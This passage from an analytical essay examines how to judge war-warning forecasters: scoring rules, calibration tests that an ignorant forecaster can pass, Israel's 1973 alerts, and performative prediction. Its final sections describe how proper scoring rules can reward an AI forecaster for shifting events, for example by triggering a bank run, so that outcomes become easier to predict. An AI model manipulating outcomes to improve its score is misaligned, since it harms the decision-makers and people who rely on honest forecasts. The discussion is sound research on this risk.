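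In a year with a war, though, the forecaster who said 0.1% scores 2.3 points lower than the one who said 1%, and in every other year scores only 0.009 points higher. By the method of the previous section, it would still take about 213 years to build up odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the better forecaster.

### Judging forecasters only on disasters

Quiet years provide little evidence about a forecaster's skill, but a score still has to include them. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that if only the disasters count, a forecaster does best by always predicting one. The public nonetheless tends to judge forecasters on the disasters alone. The paper gives the example of L'Aquila, where an earthquake killed 309 people in 2009. An Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison each for failing to warn the public. The country's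 supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

They demonstrate this with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part. The outcomes have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the unpredictable part accounts for two thirds of the variance. A "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and how widely outcomes spread around it. An "unconditional" forecaster knows only the overall distribution. An "extremist" knows everything the perfect forecaster knows but adds 2.5 to every forecast, which is a huge error on this scale. Lerch and colleagues scored all three on 10,000 outcomes, and then on only the largest 5%. Lower numbers are better in both halves of the table, because they reverse the sign of the logarithmic score:

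| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, largest 5% | Logarithmic score, all outcomes | Logarithmic score, largest 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist, who always exaggerates, is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme outcomes. Outcomes reach the top 5% partly because their unpredictable part was large, so even the perfect forecasts look too low in those cases, and the extremist's exaggeration happens to make up the difference. The effect disappears when outcomes are mostly predictable, but the outbreak of war is probably much closer to the unpredictable end.

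The same thing happens with real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models that forecast American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The most accurate model over the whole period did worse than a simpler one when scored only on the roughly 10% of quarters with very low growth or very high inflation. The scores for the high-inflation quarters also made no sense, because all four models appeared to forecast inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter.

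Giving disasters extra weight, without ignoring the quiet years completely, leads to a milder version of the problem. Suppose a case counts w times as much if war breaks out. Under any proper scoring rule, a forecaster who believes the probability is q then gets the best expected score by announcing

wq / (wq + 1 − q)

If wars count a hundredfold, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% should announce about 50%, so the rule is no longer proper.

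A hit rate has the same defect when it is reported without the false-alarm rate, since a system that always warns has a hit rate of 100%. An inquiry into a surprise attack also examines only a case in which an attack happened. It will usually find some analyst who predicted the attack, and it should ask how many other attacks that analyst predicted.

Selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome is safe, however, because a good forecaster's probabilities should match the frequency of events within any group chosen this way. A government could, for example, examine every occasion when a system gave a probability above 10%.

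### What scores cannot detect about the largest wars

Forecasters may be asked how bad a war could get, as well as whether it will happen. Their answer might be a distribution, which gives a probability for every possible number of deaths. The tail of the distribution covers the most extreme outcomes, and it is heavy if the probabilities fall slowly as the number of deaths grows.

Small differences in the tail of a distribution can greatly change how severe its rare events are. *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two distributions of water levels that have the same median of one metre but differ slightly in how heavy their tails are. The level that the water has a 1% chance of exceeding is 99 metres under one and 138 metres under the other.

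Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no proper scoring rule can reliably detect differences between the tails of distributions. For any proper scoring rule and any margin, however small, there is a forecast whose tail is wrong but whose expected score is within that margin of the true distribution's score.

The proof uses a mixture of the two distributions, with a small weight λ on F and the rest on G. The mixture's expected score differs from the score for G by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed number, so a small enough λ brings the two scores as close as we like. But for every λ above zero, the tail of the mixture is as heavy as the tail of F, because far enough out almost all of the probability comes from F. If λ is one in a million, no realistic record would reveal the difference.

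A one-in-a-million error in a forecast usually makes no difference to a decision. But it can matter if someone uses the forecast to calculate expected deaths, because with a heavy enough tail, even a tiny weight on F could account for most of the total.

A forecast of a single yes-or-no event can still be scored, despite the theorem. The probability of an event is the average of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and squared error is a valid score for an average, as Brehmer and Strokorb's first example shows. Questions such as "Will there be a war between these two states next year?" and "Will a war kill more than a million people by 2030?" can therefore be scored, but the expected difference in score between a good answer and a bad one may be very small. This is a practical problem, which more cases or a more sensitive score can reduce.

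### Weighted scores and tail calibration

One remedy is to weight the questions instead of the outcomes. A forecast of the number of deaths implies answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether there will be more than a thousand deaths or more than ten thousand. A threshold-weighted score adds up the Brier scores for these questions and gives more weight to those with high thresholds. The score remains proper because the weights are the same whatever happens.

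In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a score that counted only thresholds above 1.64 restored the correct ranking of the forecasters. But the perfect forecaster, at 0.018, scored only slightly better than the unconditional one, at 0.019, while the extremist scored 0.575.

These scores can also go wrong when there are few extreme cases. If no outcome in the record is above the threshold, the score depends only on how much probability each forecaster gave to outcomes above it, and whoever gave the least scores best. Lerch and colleagues tested this with samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution. As they raised the threshold, the tests switched from favouring the better forecast to favouring one that gave extreme outcomes too little probability. A record without a very large war would similarly favour the forecaster who thought such wars were least likely.

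The weighting also adds no information. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, when one of two competing forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test between them is the likelihood ratio test, which compares their ordinary logarithmic scores. Lerch and colleagues accordingly found that weighting had limited benefits.

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, take a different approach. They show that using several proper scores together doesn't escape Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem, and suggest checking the calibration of the tail directly. The check has two parts:

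- Occurrence. Count how many outcomes exceeded a high threshold, and divide by the number that the forecasts implied. The ratio should approach 1 as the threshold rises.
- Severity. Look only at the outcomes that exceeded the threshold, and see whether they were as far above it as the forecasts implied. For example, about a tenth of them should fall in the top tenth of the range that the forecasts gave for such cases.

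A forecaster can pass the usual calibration checks but fail these checks for extreme events. Allen and colleagues applied them to one-day-ahead rain forecasts for 112 European weather stations in 2017 and 2018. Statistical correction made the forecasts much better calibrated overall, but they still understated the probability of very heavy rain, and the error grew as the threshold rose. Someone who looked only at the usual checks would have trusted the forecasts of very heavy rain, even though these were the least reliable.

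This is strong evidence that forecasts can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated at the extremes. The method also needs a lot of data. Allen and colleagues had 81,548 forecasts with known outcomes, but rainfall exceeded their highest threshold, 15 millimetres, only about 0.5% of the time, which would leave roughly 400 cases. The same share of the 95 wars in the Correlates of War dataset would be less than one war.

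Yes-or-no forecasts of war can be checked only by comparing how often war occurred with how often the forecasts implied it would. If a system gave a 1% chance of war on 200 occasions, there should have been about two wars. But even if every forecast was right, there is a 13% chance of seeing none, so the absence of wars would not show that the forecasts were too high.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

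Calibration has another weakness as evidence, unrelated to rarity. "Asymptotic Calibration" (Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster who knows nothing about a subject can become calibrated in the long run, whatever happens.

The forecaster has to choose some of its forecasts at random. If it didn't, an opponent who knew its method could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50% and prevent it whenever the forecast was 50% or more, so the forecasts would never match how often the event followed them.

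Foster later gave a simple proof. Roughly, the forecaster announces only multiples of 10% and tallies how often the event has followed each one. Before each forecast, it looks for two neighbouring values, such as 30% and 40%, where the event has happened too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one. An event can't happen too seldom after forecasts of 0% or too often after forecasts of 100%, so there is always such a pair unless one of the values is already exactly calibrated, in which case the forecaster can use that value instead.

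The forecaster then picks one of the two values with a weighted coin. If the event happens, picking 30% increases the error there, while picking 40% reduces the error there. If it doesn't happen, the reverse is true. With the right weights, the expected effects nearly cancel out either way. The errors therefore grow much more slowly than the number of forecasts, so the observed frequencies end up close to the announced probabilities, and a finer grid brings them closer.

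Alvaro Sandroni showed in "The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts" (2003) that no test on a fixed number of forecasts can catch a forecaster who knows nothing, if it also reliably passes anyone who announces the true probabilities. He treats the test as a game against an opponent who chooses the true probabilities. A forecaster who knew the opponent's choice could pass by announcing it. The minimax theorem then implies that there is a single random strategy that passes just as reliably whatever the opponent chooses, so the forecaster doesn't need to know anything.

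Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended this in "Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests" (2008) to tests with no fixed end. Their result covers any test in which whether a forecaster fails at a given date depends only on the outcomes and forecasts up to that date, which is how practically every real track record works.

Sellers of warning systems are unlikely to use such a strategy. With rare events they wouldn't need to, because repeating the base rate is enough to be calibrated. Still, the theorems establish that passing a calibration test is weak evidence of knowledge, even over a very long record.

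But these results apply to a forecaster tested alone. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in "Comparative Testing of Experts" (2008) that the problem largely disappears when one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities. Their test compares the likelihood each gave to what happened. Whatever strategy the ignorant forecaster uses, the chance that the likelihood ratio ever reaches 20 to 1 in its favour is at most 5%. The test will favour the informed forecaster unless the ignorant one's forecasts are nearly always close to the true probabilities, in which case picking the wrong forecaster matters less.

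A track record can quickly show that a system's forecasts are more informative than those of a simple rival. Suppose one system gives every country a probability of 1%, while another gives 9.1% to the most dangerous tenth of countries and 0.1% to the rest. If the second system is right, both are perfectly calibrated, but the likelihood ratio would reach 20 to 1 in the second system's favour after about 163 country-years on average. That is less than two years if the systems cover 100 countries and the outcomes are independent. The comparison would not show that the 0.1% for a particular country is right.

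Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a related test in "Testing Multiple Forecasters" (2008), which checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. On the days when one forecaster says 30% and another says 70%, for example, the event can't happen both 30% and 70% of the time, so at least one of them must fail if there are enough such days. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass whatever the others do, and an ignorant one will fail except in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense. But the test divides the record into many small groups. Two forecasters who both use multiples of 10% can produce 121 combinations, and wars between states are so rare that most combinations would contain no wars for a very long time.

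## What can be learned when a warning is followed by peace

The scores in the previous section count a warning as an error if no attack follows. That is reasonable for tornado warnings, because a warning can't stop a tornado. But an attacker can see its target preparing after a warning and call off the attack.

A warned attack may fail to come for four reasons. There may never have been a threat. The attacker may have meant to strike but given up because of the response to the warning, such as a mobilisation or a diplomatic threat. The attacker may have postponed the attack or changed its plans for an unrelated reason, such as a late delivery of weapons. Or the risk may have been real but no attack happened to follow, which is the usual outcome when the risk is 30%. Only the first case is a plain false alarm, but the entry in the track record is the same for all four.

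### How much a peaceful outcome counts

Suppose a government doesn't know whether its warning system is sharp or alarmist. If it is sharp, 70% of its warnings reflect real threats, and if it is alarmist, only 10% do. The government responds to every warning, and its response stops 80% of real attacks. Peace follows a warning either because there was no threat or because the response worked, so its probability is

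sharp: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.86

alarmist: 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.98

The likelihood ratio is 0.86/0.98, or 0.88, so peace after a warning is slight evidence that the system is alarmist. A government that gave the system a 50% chance of being sharp would lower that to 47%.

The result depends heavily on how well the response works. The last column of this table gives the number of warnings in a row that would have to end in peace before the odds shifted by 20 to 1 towards "alarmist":

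| Real attacks stopped by the response | Peace if sharp | Peace if alarmist | Likelihood ratio | Warnings needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 8 |
| 80% | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 23 |
| 95% | 0.965 | 0.995 | 0.97 | 98 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 | No number is enough |

A government that ignored warnings could identify an alarmist system after three that were followed by peace. A government whose response always prevented an attack would learn nothing from any number of them. Withholding the response at random would recover some of the information, but could leave a real threat unanswered. The top row is a little optimistic because it assumes that every real threat becomes an attack if nobody responds. If a third of real threats would come to nothing anyway, the ratio without a response is 0.57 instead of 0.33.

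A war after a warning is much more informative than peace. With an 80% effective response, the probability of war after a warning is 14% if the system is sharp and 2% if it is alarmist, a ratio of 7. One such war is enough to offset about 15 peaceful outcomes. The ratio stays at 7 however well the response works, as long as it sometimes fails, but a better response means fewer wars to learn from.

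People who disagree about the system will also explain the same peace differently. If the system is sharp, the response stopped an attack in 65% (0.56/0.86) of the cases where peace follows a warning. If it is alarmist, the response stopped an attack in 8% of those cases. Supporters will therefore usually think an attack was prevented and critics will usually think the warning was a false alarm, though both are reasoning correctly from their own assumptions.

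Chan (1979), in *The Intelligence of Stupidity*, argued that assessing warnings requires considering the policies around them as well as their accuracy. One reason, shown in the table, is that the same peaceful outcome can be fairly strong evidence or nearly worthless, depending on what the government did after the warning. A list of warnings and outcomes therefore needs to include the government's responses.

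### The alert of spring 1973

In 1973, Israel had a warning in May that was not followed by war, then suffered a surprise attack in October.

Israel had held Egypt's Sinai peninsula and Syria's Golan Heights since the 1967 war. According to *Enigma*, a Brookings history of the intelligence failure, reservists made up 80% of Israel's army, so it needed at least two days' notice of an attack to call them up. In 1972, military intelligence had promised in writing that five or six days' notice was much more likely.

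That promise rested on a theory that Israelis came to call "the conception". The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the war, described it as the belief that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to strike Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. Much of the theory came from a credible source, Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's late president Nasser who was spying for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. He had supplied scores of secret documents, including Egypt's plan of attack.

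The first alarm came in late 1972, when Mossad sources reported that President Anwar Sadat had ordered the Egyptian army to open fire at the end of December. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes the meeting that Prime Minister Golda Meir called to discuss the warning. Eli Zeira, the new head of military intelligence, put the chance that Egypt would try to cross the Suez Canal at "close to zero". December passed quietly, and reports arrived that Sadat had backed down for the moment.

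In April 1973 Marwan sent the Mossad the code word for imminent war and said that it would begin in mid-May. He added that Algerian and Libyan aircraft were on their way to Egypt, the kind of air power that Egypt was waiting for, according to the conception. On April 24 Zeira told ministers that the warning came from good sources but that Egypt was unlikely to open fire in May. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making* quotes the minutes, in which Zeira reasoned that Egypt had no chance of winning and was making threats for effect. Meir was less sure, and pointed out that Israel's neighbours did not always act logically.

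Defence minister Moshe Dayan and chief of staff David Elazar prepared for war anyway, calling up some reserves and moving a few units forward in an alert known as Blue-White. The Egyptian army then stood down. The journalist Abraham Rabinovich writes in *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) that insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had stayed calm, and that Dayan and Elazar were both reluctant to challenge his analyses afterwards.

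Elazar and Dayan had taken precautions in case Zeira was wrong, which removed most of the evidence the outcome could have given them about his judgement. Suppose a reliable analyst's all-clears are wrong 2% of the time and an overconfident analyst's 20% of the time. If Israel had done nothing, peace would have been about 1.23 times as likely after an all-clear from the reliable analyst as after one from the overconfident analyst (0.98/0.80). If Israel's preparations would have stopped 80% of attacks, that ratio falls to 1.04 (0.996/0.96).

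### October

When the May exercise ended, many of the Egyptian guns, the bridging equipment and the anti-aircraft missiles stayed near the canal. Over the following months, Marwan reported that Sadat no longer thought the long-range aircraft necessary, because the anti-aircraft missiles could protect an army that went only a few miles into Sinai. Egypt also received Soviet Scud missiles that could reach Tel Aviv. The conception no longer described Egyptian policy, and Marwan, who had originally told Israel about that policy, had also told it about the change.

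On September 25 King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel and told Meir that the Syrian army was in position to attack and that Egypt would probably join. Rabinovich counts another 11 war warnings from foreign intelligence sources that month. Dayan thought war unlikely but sent tanks to the Golan, roughly doubling the number there. Brookings credits these reinforcements with saving the front.

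At a meeting on October 3, Aryeh Shalev, the head of research in military intelligence, told Meir that the Egyptian build-up was an exercise. He reminded her that his department had been right during the May alert, and again judged the risk low. Syria now had 850 tanks deployed forward, up from 250 during that alert, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two. Shalev called the Syrian deployment posturing. At the end Meir shook his hand and thanked him for calming her down.

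Zeira later gave the inquiry a similar explanation. The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* reports his argument that Egypt had massed troops in 1971, 1972 and May 1973, so an officer who saw it happen a fourth time would take it for a drill. But three build-ups are very weak evidence that a fourth would be a drill. By the formula for perfect runs, three build-ups without an attack are compatible, at 95% confidence, with attacks following up to 63% of build-ups. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for an observer with no other information, the fourth build-up would have a one-in-five chance of ending in war. Zeira did have other information, but much of it, such as the number of Syrian tanks, pointed towards war.

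On October 5 the department still rated the probability of war as "low", and even "lower than low". Marwan's final warning reached the military at about 4.30 the next morning and gave the hour of attack as 6 p.m. Egypt and Syria attacked at about 2 p.m., and 2,656 Israelis were killed in the war.

The Agranat Commission mainly blamed Zeira and Shalev. It found no grounds for the promise of advance warning, and it found that the army had relied on that promise so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding off an attack on both fronts without the reserves. It concluded that Elazar should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of that week, and that he should leave his post. In April 1973 Elazar had prepared for war against Zeira's advice, and no war had come, which made Zeira look right.

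Richard Betts wrote in "Surprise Despite Warning" (1980) that most major wars since 1939 had begun with surprise attacks, although the victims usually had substantial evidence beforehand. He thought that scholars worried too much about collecting better intelligence and too little about how leaders respond to the warnings they already have. In *Surprise Attack*, he again blamed the disbelief of political leaders.

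The Israeli case fits this only in part, because Meir was less sure than the analysts that war was unlikely, and they told her not to worry. Still, the spring alert helps explain how doubting a warning comes to seem reasonable. A leader who has seen several warnings pass without war seems to have good reason to doubt the next one, even if the responses to those warnings kept the peace. This is the paradox of warning, in which each warning that prevents an attack looks like another false alarm.

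### Did Egypt mean to attack in May?

Whether the spring warning was a false alarm depends on what would have happened without the alert, and historians still disagree about that.

The usual view in Israel and the West is that Egypt and Syria were about to attack and that Israel's measures deterred them. Rabinovich agrees that Sadat meant to go to war in May, but argues that he delayed because Syria's president, Hafez Assad, needed a few months to absorb new Soviet weapons, not because Israel deterred him. On this account, Zeira correctly predicted that war would not come in May, but his reasons were wrong.

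Others credit Soviet diplomacy. Andropov (1973), then head of the KGB, thought an attack possible before or during the coming summit between Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev. To prevent it, Moscow sent a senior official to speak to Sadat and Assad. The book chapter *We Will be Two Ismails* reports that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, took credit for getting the Soviets to make Sadat wait until after the summit. It also cites evidence that Egypt and Syria had already chosen October, in which case neither Kissinger nor the Israeli alert delayed the attack.

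The historian Yoav Gelber rejects the usual view altogether in *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013). He compared memoirs with the minutes of Israeli government and general staff meetings, and concluded that Israel's leaders did not regard war as imminent that spring. Their measures were for the medium and long term, and they called up the reserves for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. The arrival of foreign aircraft in Egypt alarmed them because it meant the conception no longer ruled out a war. The government then ordered the army to prepare for one at the end of the summer.

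Gelber's evidence is strongest on what Israelis thought at the time, since minutes are more reliable than the memories of generals defending their reputations. Even on this point, a contemporary account differs. Schlesinger (1973), then director of the CIA, wrote on May 5 in *Assessment of Indications of Hostilities Between the Arab States and Israel* that the Israelis were probably more worried than their intelligence assessments indicated. Israeli minutes are at best indirect evidence of what Egypt intended. The equipment that Egypt left by the canal does not settle that question either, because Egypt would have had reason to leave it there whether it had postponed a May attack or had always planned one for October.

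Sadat may not have decided whether to attack. American diplomats reported in the State Department's *Telegram From the U.S. Interests Section in Cairo* that he was telling important visitors he would attack in June or July, but they increasingly suspected that he had no clear idea what he would do. A CIA estimate of May 1973, quoted at length in Penney's *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2012), raised the possibility that Sadat would talk himself into a war by creating a crisis in which doing nothing seemed more dangerous to his hold on power than attacking. If he was undecided, there was a real risk of war in May but no settled plan, and no document could show that the warning was simply true or false.

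Whether a warning was right also depends on its deadline. Marwan's warning was wrong as a forecast of war in mid-May but right as a forecast of war in 1973, and an army that had stayed on alert because of it would have been ready in October. But keeping reservists mobilised for five months would have been very expensive, so the difference between May and October mattered to Israel in practice, as well as for scoring the forecast.

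### What later evidence can settle

A case provides far more evidence about a warning system once we know whether the threat was real. In the earlier example, a warning followed by peace had a likelihood ratio of 0.88. If historians could establish that the threat behind it was real, the ratio would rise to 0.70/0.10, or 7, in favour of the sharp system, and if they could establish that there was no threat, it would fall to 0.30/0.90, or 0.33. A few settled cases would therefore provide more evidence than dozens of unsettled ones. Even if the historians were right only four times out of five, the ratios would be about 2.1 and 0.48, which preserves much of the gain.

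Captured plans and prisoners are the quickest source of evidence about what an enemy intended. After the October war, Israel surveyed 4,000 captured soldiers and found only one who had known on October 3 that the attack would come on the 6th. About 95% learned of it only on the morning of the attack. Of 18 captured colonels, four knew on October 4. These figures helped establish how well Egypt had kept its secret, but no such survey is possible when a warning is followed by peace, because there are no prisoners to question.

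Spies and defectors can report on a plan that nobody carried out, as Marwan did, but it is hard to decide whether to believe them. Marwan's name became public in 2002, and people still argue about whether he was a double agent, although Brookings notes that most experts who have examined the evidence think he was not. The dispute has involved people with a stake in the answer from the start. Zeira blamed the Mossad for running a double agent who had planted the conception, and Zvi Zamir, a former head of the Mossad, sued Zeira for slander.

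Archives are better evidence, but they open too slowly to help a government decide whether to trust its present warning system. Israel released the Agranat Commission's full report in 1995, more than twenty years after the war, and even then withheld 48 pages, according to the Center for Israel Education's *Full Agranat Report Released*. Gelber's study of the spring alert came out forty years after the event.

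The archives that open do not always cover the question in dispute. Quandt (2023), who worked on the Middle East in the Nixon White House, points out that the written record of 1973 comes overwhelmingly from the American and Israeli side, while the dispute is about Egyptian intentions. The participants' accounts are a poor substitute, because Sadat had no interest in revealing how close Egypt had come to defeat and Kissinger has played down his misjudgements, such as underestimating Sadat.

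Official inquiries have their own biases. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* argues that Yigael Yadin, a member of the Agranat Commission, had already recommended in 1963 that several intelligence chiefs give the prime minister competing assessments. The commission later traced the surprise to military intelligence's monopoly on analysis, a diagnosis that suited Yadin's earlier recommendation. The diagnosis may still be right, but the overlap is a reason to want other evidence for it. Chan doubted that competing agencies would prevent surprises and thought they might make the problems worse.

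Chan also warned that retrospective case studies contain important biases, and cited experiments by Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, who asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes of Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972. Afterwards, people tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened. A general who recalls expecting war in October, or knowing that the May alert was a bluff, may be making the same honest mistake.

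Researchers also look harder for warnings that were followed by war. On May 31, 1973, the State Department's intelligence bureau put the odds of war by autumn at "better than even". The memorandum was then lost in the files. The National Security Archive (2013) describes an intermittent 15-year search, which ended when the CIA produced a copy almost forty years after the memorandum was written. People knew to search for it because its main author, Roger Merrick, had spoken about it at a conference on the war, and because an official review had called it a "case of wisdom lost". If war had not come by that autumn, historians would have had little reason to look for it.

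## Scoring a forecast that changes its own outcome

When peace follows a warning, it is hard to tell whether the warning was wrong or whether it worked. The forecaster has a similar problem when deciding what to announce. Suppose the risk of attack is 80% if the army stays in barracks and 10% if it mobilises, and a forecast of 80% would make leaders mobilise. Then 80% is the correct risk if nobody acts, but it is a bad prediction of what will happen because announcing it lowers the risk to 10%.

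The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, pointed out that predictions about Halley's comet don't affect its orbit, but a rumour that a sound bank is failing can ruin the bank. In another of his examples, two countries that think war is inevitable answer each other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the growing stockpiles help to bring the war about. Whoever predicted the war can then cite it as proof. Merton mentioned the opposite case only in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that fails because people react to it. Strategic warning is supposed to work this way. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that when we ask an AI about future risks, we want its predictions to be self-defeating.

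Some forecasts may instead help cause the events they predict. Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme told The Economist that predictions of unrest, justified or not, will tempt some regimes to crack down in advance. Such predictions may also draw unwelcome attention to people they show to be newly vulnerable. The UN's migration agency reduced the geographic detail in its published April 2026 forecast of displacement in Somalia. Provoked events also distort forecasters' track records. ACLED counts government crackdowns among the violence it tracks, so a forecast of political violence could score well because of the crackdown it caused.

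### When a public forecast can still be correct

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the debate to 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a prediction can make it false. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that a correct public forecast often exists, but the forecaster has to find a number that is still right after people have reacted to it.

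Say the risk of war is 80% without a warning, and announcing a probability p cuts it by a fraction 0.9p, because leaders take more precautions when the forecast is more alarming. The risk after the announcement is

q = 0.8 × (1 − 0.9p)

The forecast is self-consistent if q equals p, which happens only at p = 0.8/1.72, or about 0.47, so a forecaster who announces 47% will have given the correct probability.

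The general argument can be drawn as a graph, with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting risk up the side. Both run from 0 to 1, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal, where the two are equal, and ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a self-consistent forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to several quantities at once.

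Suppose leaders mobilise if the forecast is 50% or more and do nothing otherwise, and mobilising cuts the risk from 80% to 10%. Any forecast below 50% then leaves the risk at 80%, and any forecast of 50% or more reduces it to 10%, so no announced probability is correct. The same is true for any threshold above 10% and no higher than 80%.

A correct forecast would be possible again if the leaders were a little unpredictable. If their chance of mobilising rose steadily from zero at a forecast of 45% to certainty at 55%, the self-consistent forecast would be 49.4%. At that forecast they would mobilise 44% of the time, which is close to the point where they are most undecided.

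Finding the self-consistent number is also difficult because the forecaster must know how everyone will react, including how much they will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If the warning in the first example cut the risk by 0.5p instead of 0.9p, the self-consistent forecast would be 57%. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a correct forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

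A more basic objection is that leaders need to know the risk both with and without a precaution to decide whether it is worth taking. The self-consistent forecast of 47% combines the two risks, so it doesn't show that the risk is 80% if they do nothing.

### Models that learn from the results of their own warnings

Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, a term from a 2020 paper of that name by Perdomo and colleagues. The paper treats the data a model is used on as dependent on the model. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from its use. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have lower error when each is scored on the data its own use produces.

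The distinction matters because developers retrain their models. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, warns that acting on a prediction can degrade the model's performance, including when the purpose was to prevent the predicted outcome. In the first example, a model trained on crises where no warning was issued forecasts 80%, and the risk falls to 22%. If the developer retrains it on those outcomes, it forecasts 22%, and the risk rises to 64%. The next forecasts are 64%, 34% and 56%, and they eventually settle at 47%. If leaders mobilise only when the forecast is at least 50%, the forecasts never settle. A forecast of 80% leads them to mobilise, which lowers the risk to 10%. The retrained model then forecasts 10%, so they don't mobilise, and the risk returns to 80%. Since wars are rare, each round could take decades.

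Perdomo proves that randomising, as in Foster and Vohra's theorem, can make a forecaster calibrated even when people react to its forecasts. In the threshold example, the forecaster could randomly announce 50% three times in seven and 49% otherwise. Leaders would mobilise three times in seven, and war would follow half of all forecasts. The forecaster would pass a calibration check that grouped 49% and 50% together, although the risk of war was 80% after a 49% forecast and 10% after a 50% forecast. Perdomo warns that forecasts can pass such checks and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

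### How a proper score comes to reward a wrong forecast

A forecaster that announces p when the true probability is q has an expected Brier score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The score normally rewards honesty because the forecaster can change only the first term. But if the forecast affects the outcome, the forecaster can also change the second term, which measures how unpredictable the event is. This term is largest when q is 50% and zero when war is certain or impossible. A forecaster can therefore improve its expected score by giving up some accuracy to push the risk of war towards either extreme.

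Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, another forecast can score better than the only self-consistent one, meaning the only one that matches the true probabilities once people have reacted to it. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it is at the edge of the range of possible forecasts. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes each, the best-scoring forecasts were an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

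The table applies the Brier score to the two war examples and some variations. The last row uses a bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, in which a newspaper's AI estimates the chance of a run and readers use the estimate to decide whether to withdraw their money.

| Situation | Self-consistent forecast | Best-scoring forecast | Risk after that forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of 80%, cut gradually by the warning | 46.5% | 47.5% | 45.8% |
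| Risk of 20%, cut gradually by the warning | 16.9% | 21.3% | 16.2% |
| Leaders mobilise at 50% | None | 50% | 10% |
| Leaders mobilise at 70% | None | Just under 70% | 80% |
| Bank run | 10%, 60% or 90% | 100% | 94.6% |

In the first row the distortion is tiny, because near 50% a forecaster gains little by shifting the risk slightly. In the second row, a more alarming forecast makes peace more certain, so the forecaster can score better by exaggerating, which is at least the safer way to err.

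The last two rows are much worse. If leaders mobilise at 70%, a forecaster that announces 70% gets an expected score of 0.45, because the army mobilises and war usually doesn't follow. Announcing slightly less keeps the army at home, leaves the risk of war at 80%, and gets a better score of 0.17. In the bank example, the honest forecast of 10% scores 0.09, while announcing that a run is certain scores 0.054 and very probably destroys the bank.

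An AI that learned to maximise its score might prefer forecasts that make the world easier to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises this concern about AI systems that only answer questions, and adds that trying to make the world more predictable can be very dangerous even if the prediction doesn't come true. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), Alan Chan also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation.

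The danger depends on how the developer trains the model. A model trained on questions about 2023 can't improve its score by influencing events, because they have already happened. The incentive appears when a developer rewards live forecasts that decision-makers read and the model can predict their reactions. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest treating the outcome as fixed while adjusting the forecast to match it, which leads towards self-consistent forecasts without rewarding the model for choosing the most predictable one. But a government that buys whichever system has the best live record could still select for influence. In *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner similarly argue that a firm with no influence can do well only by predicting better, while one with a lot of influence can also steer people.

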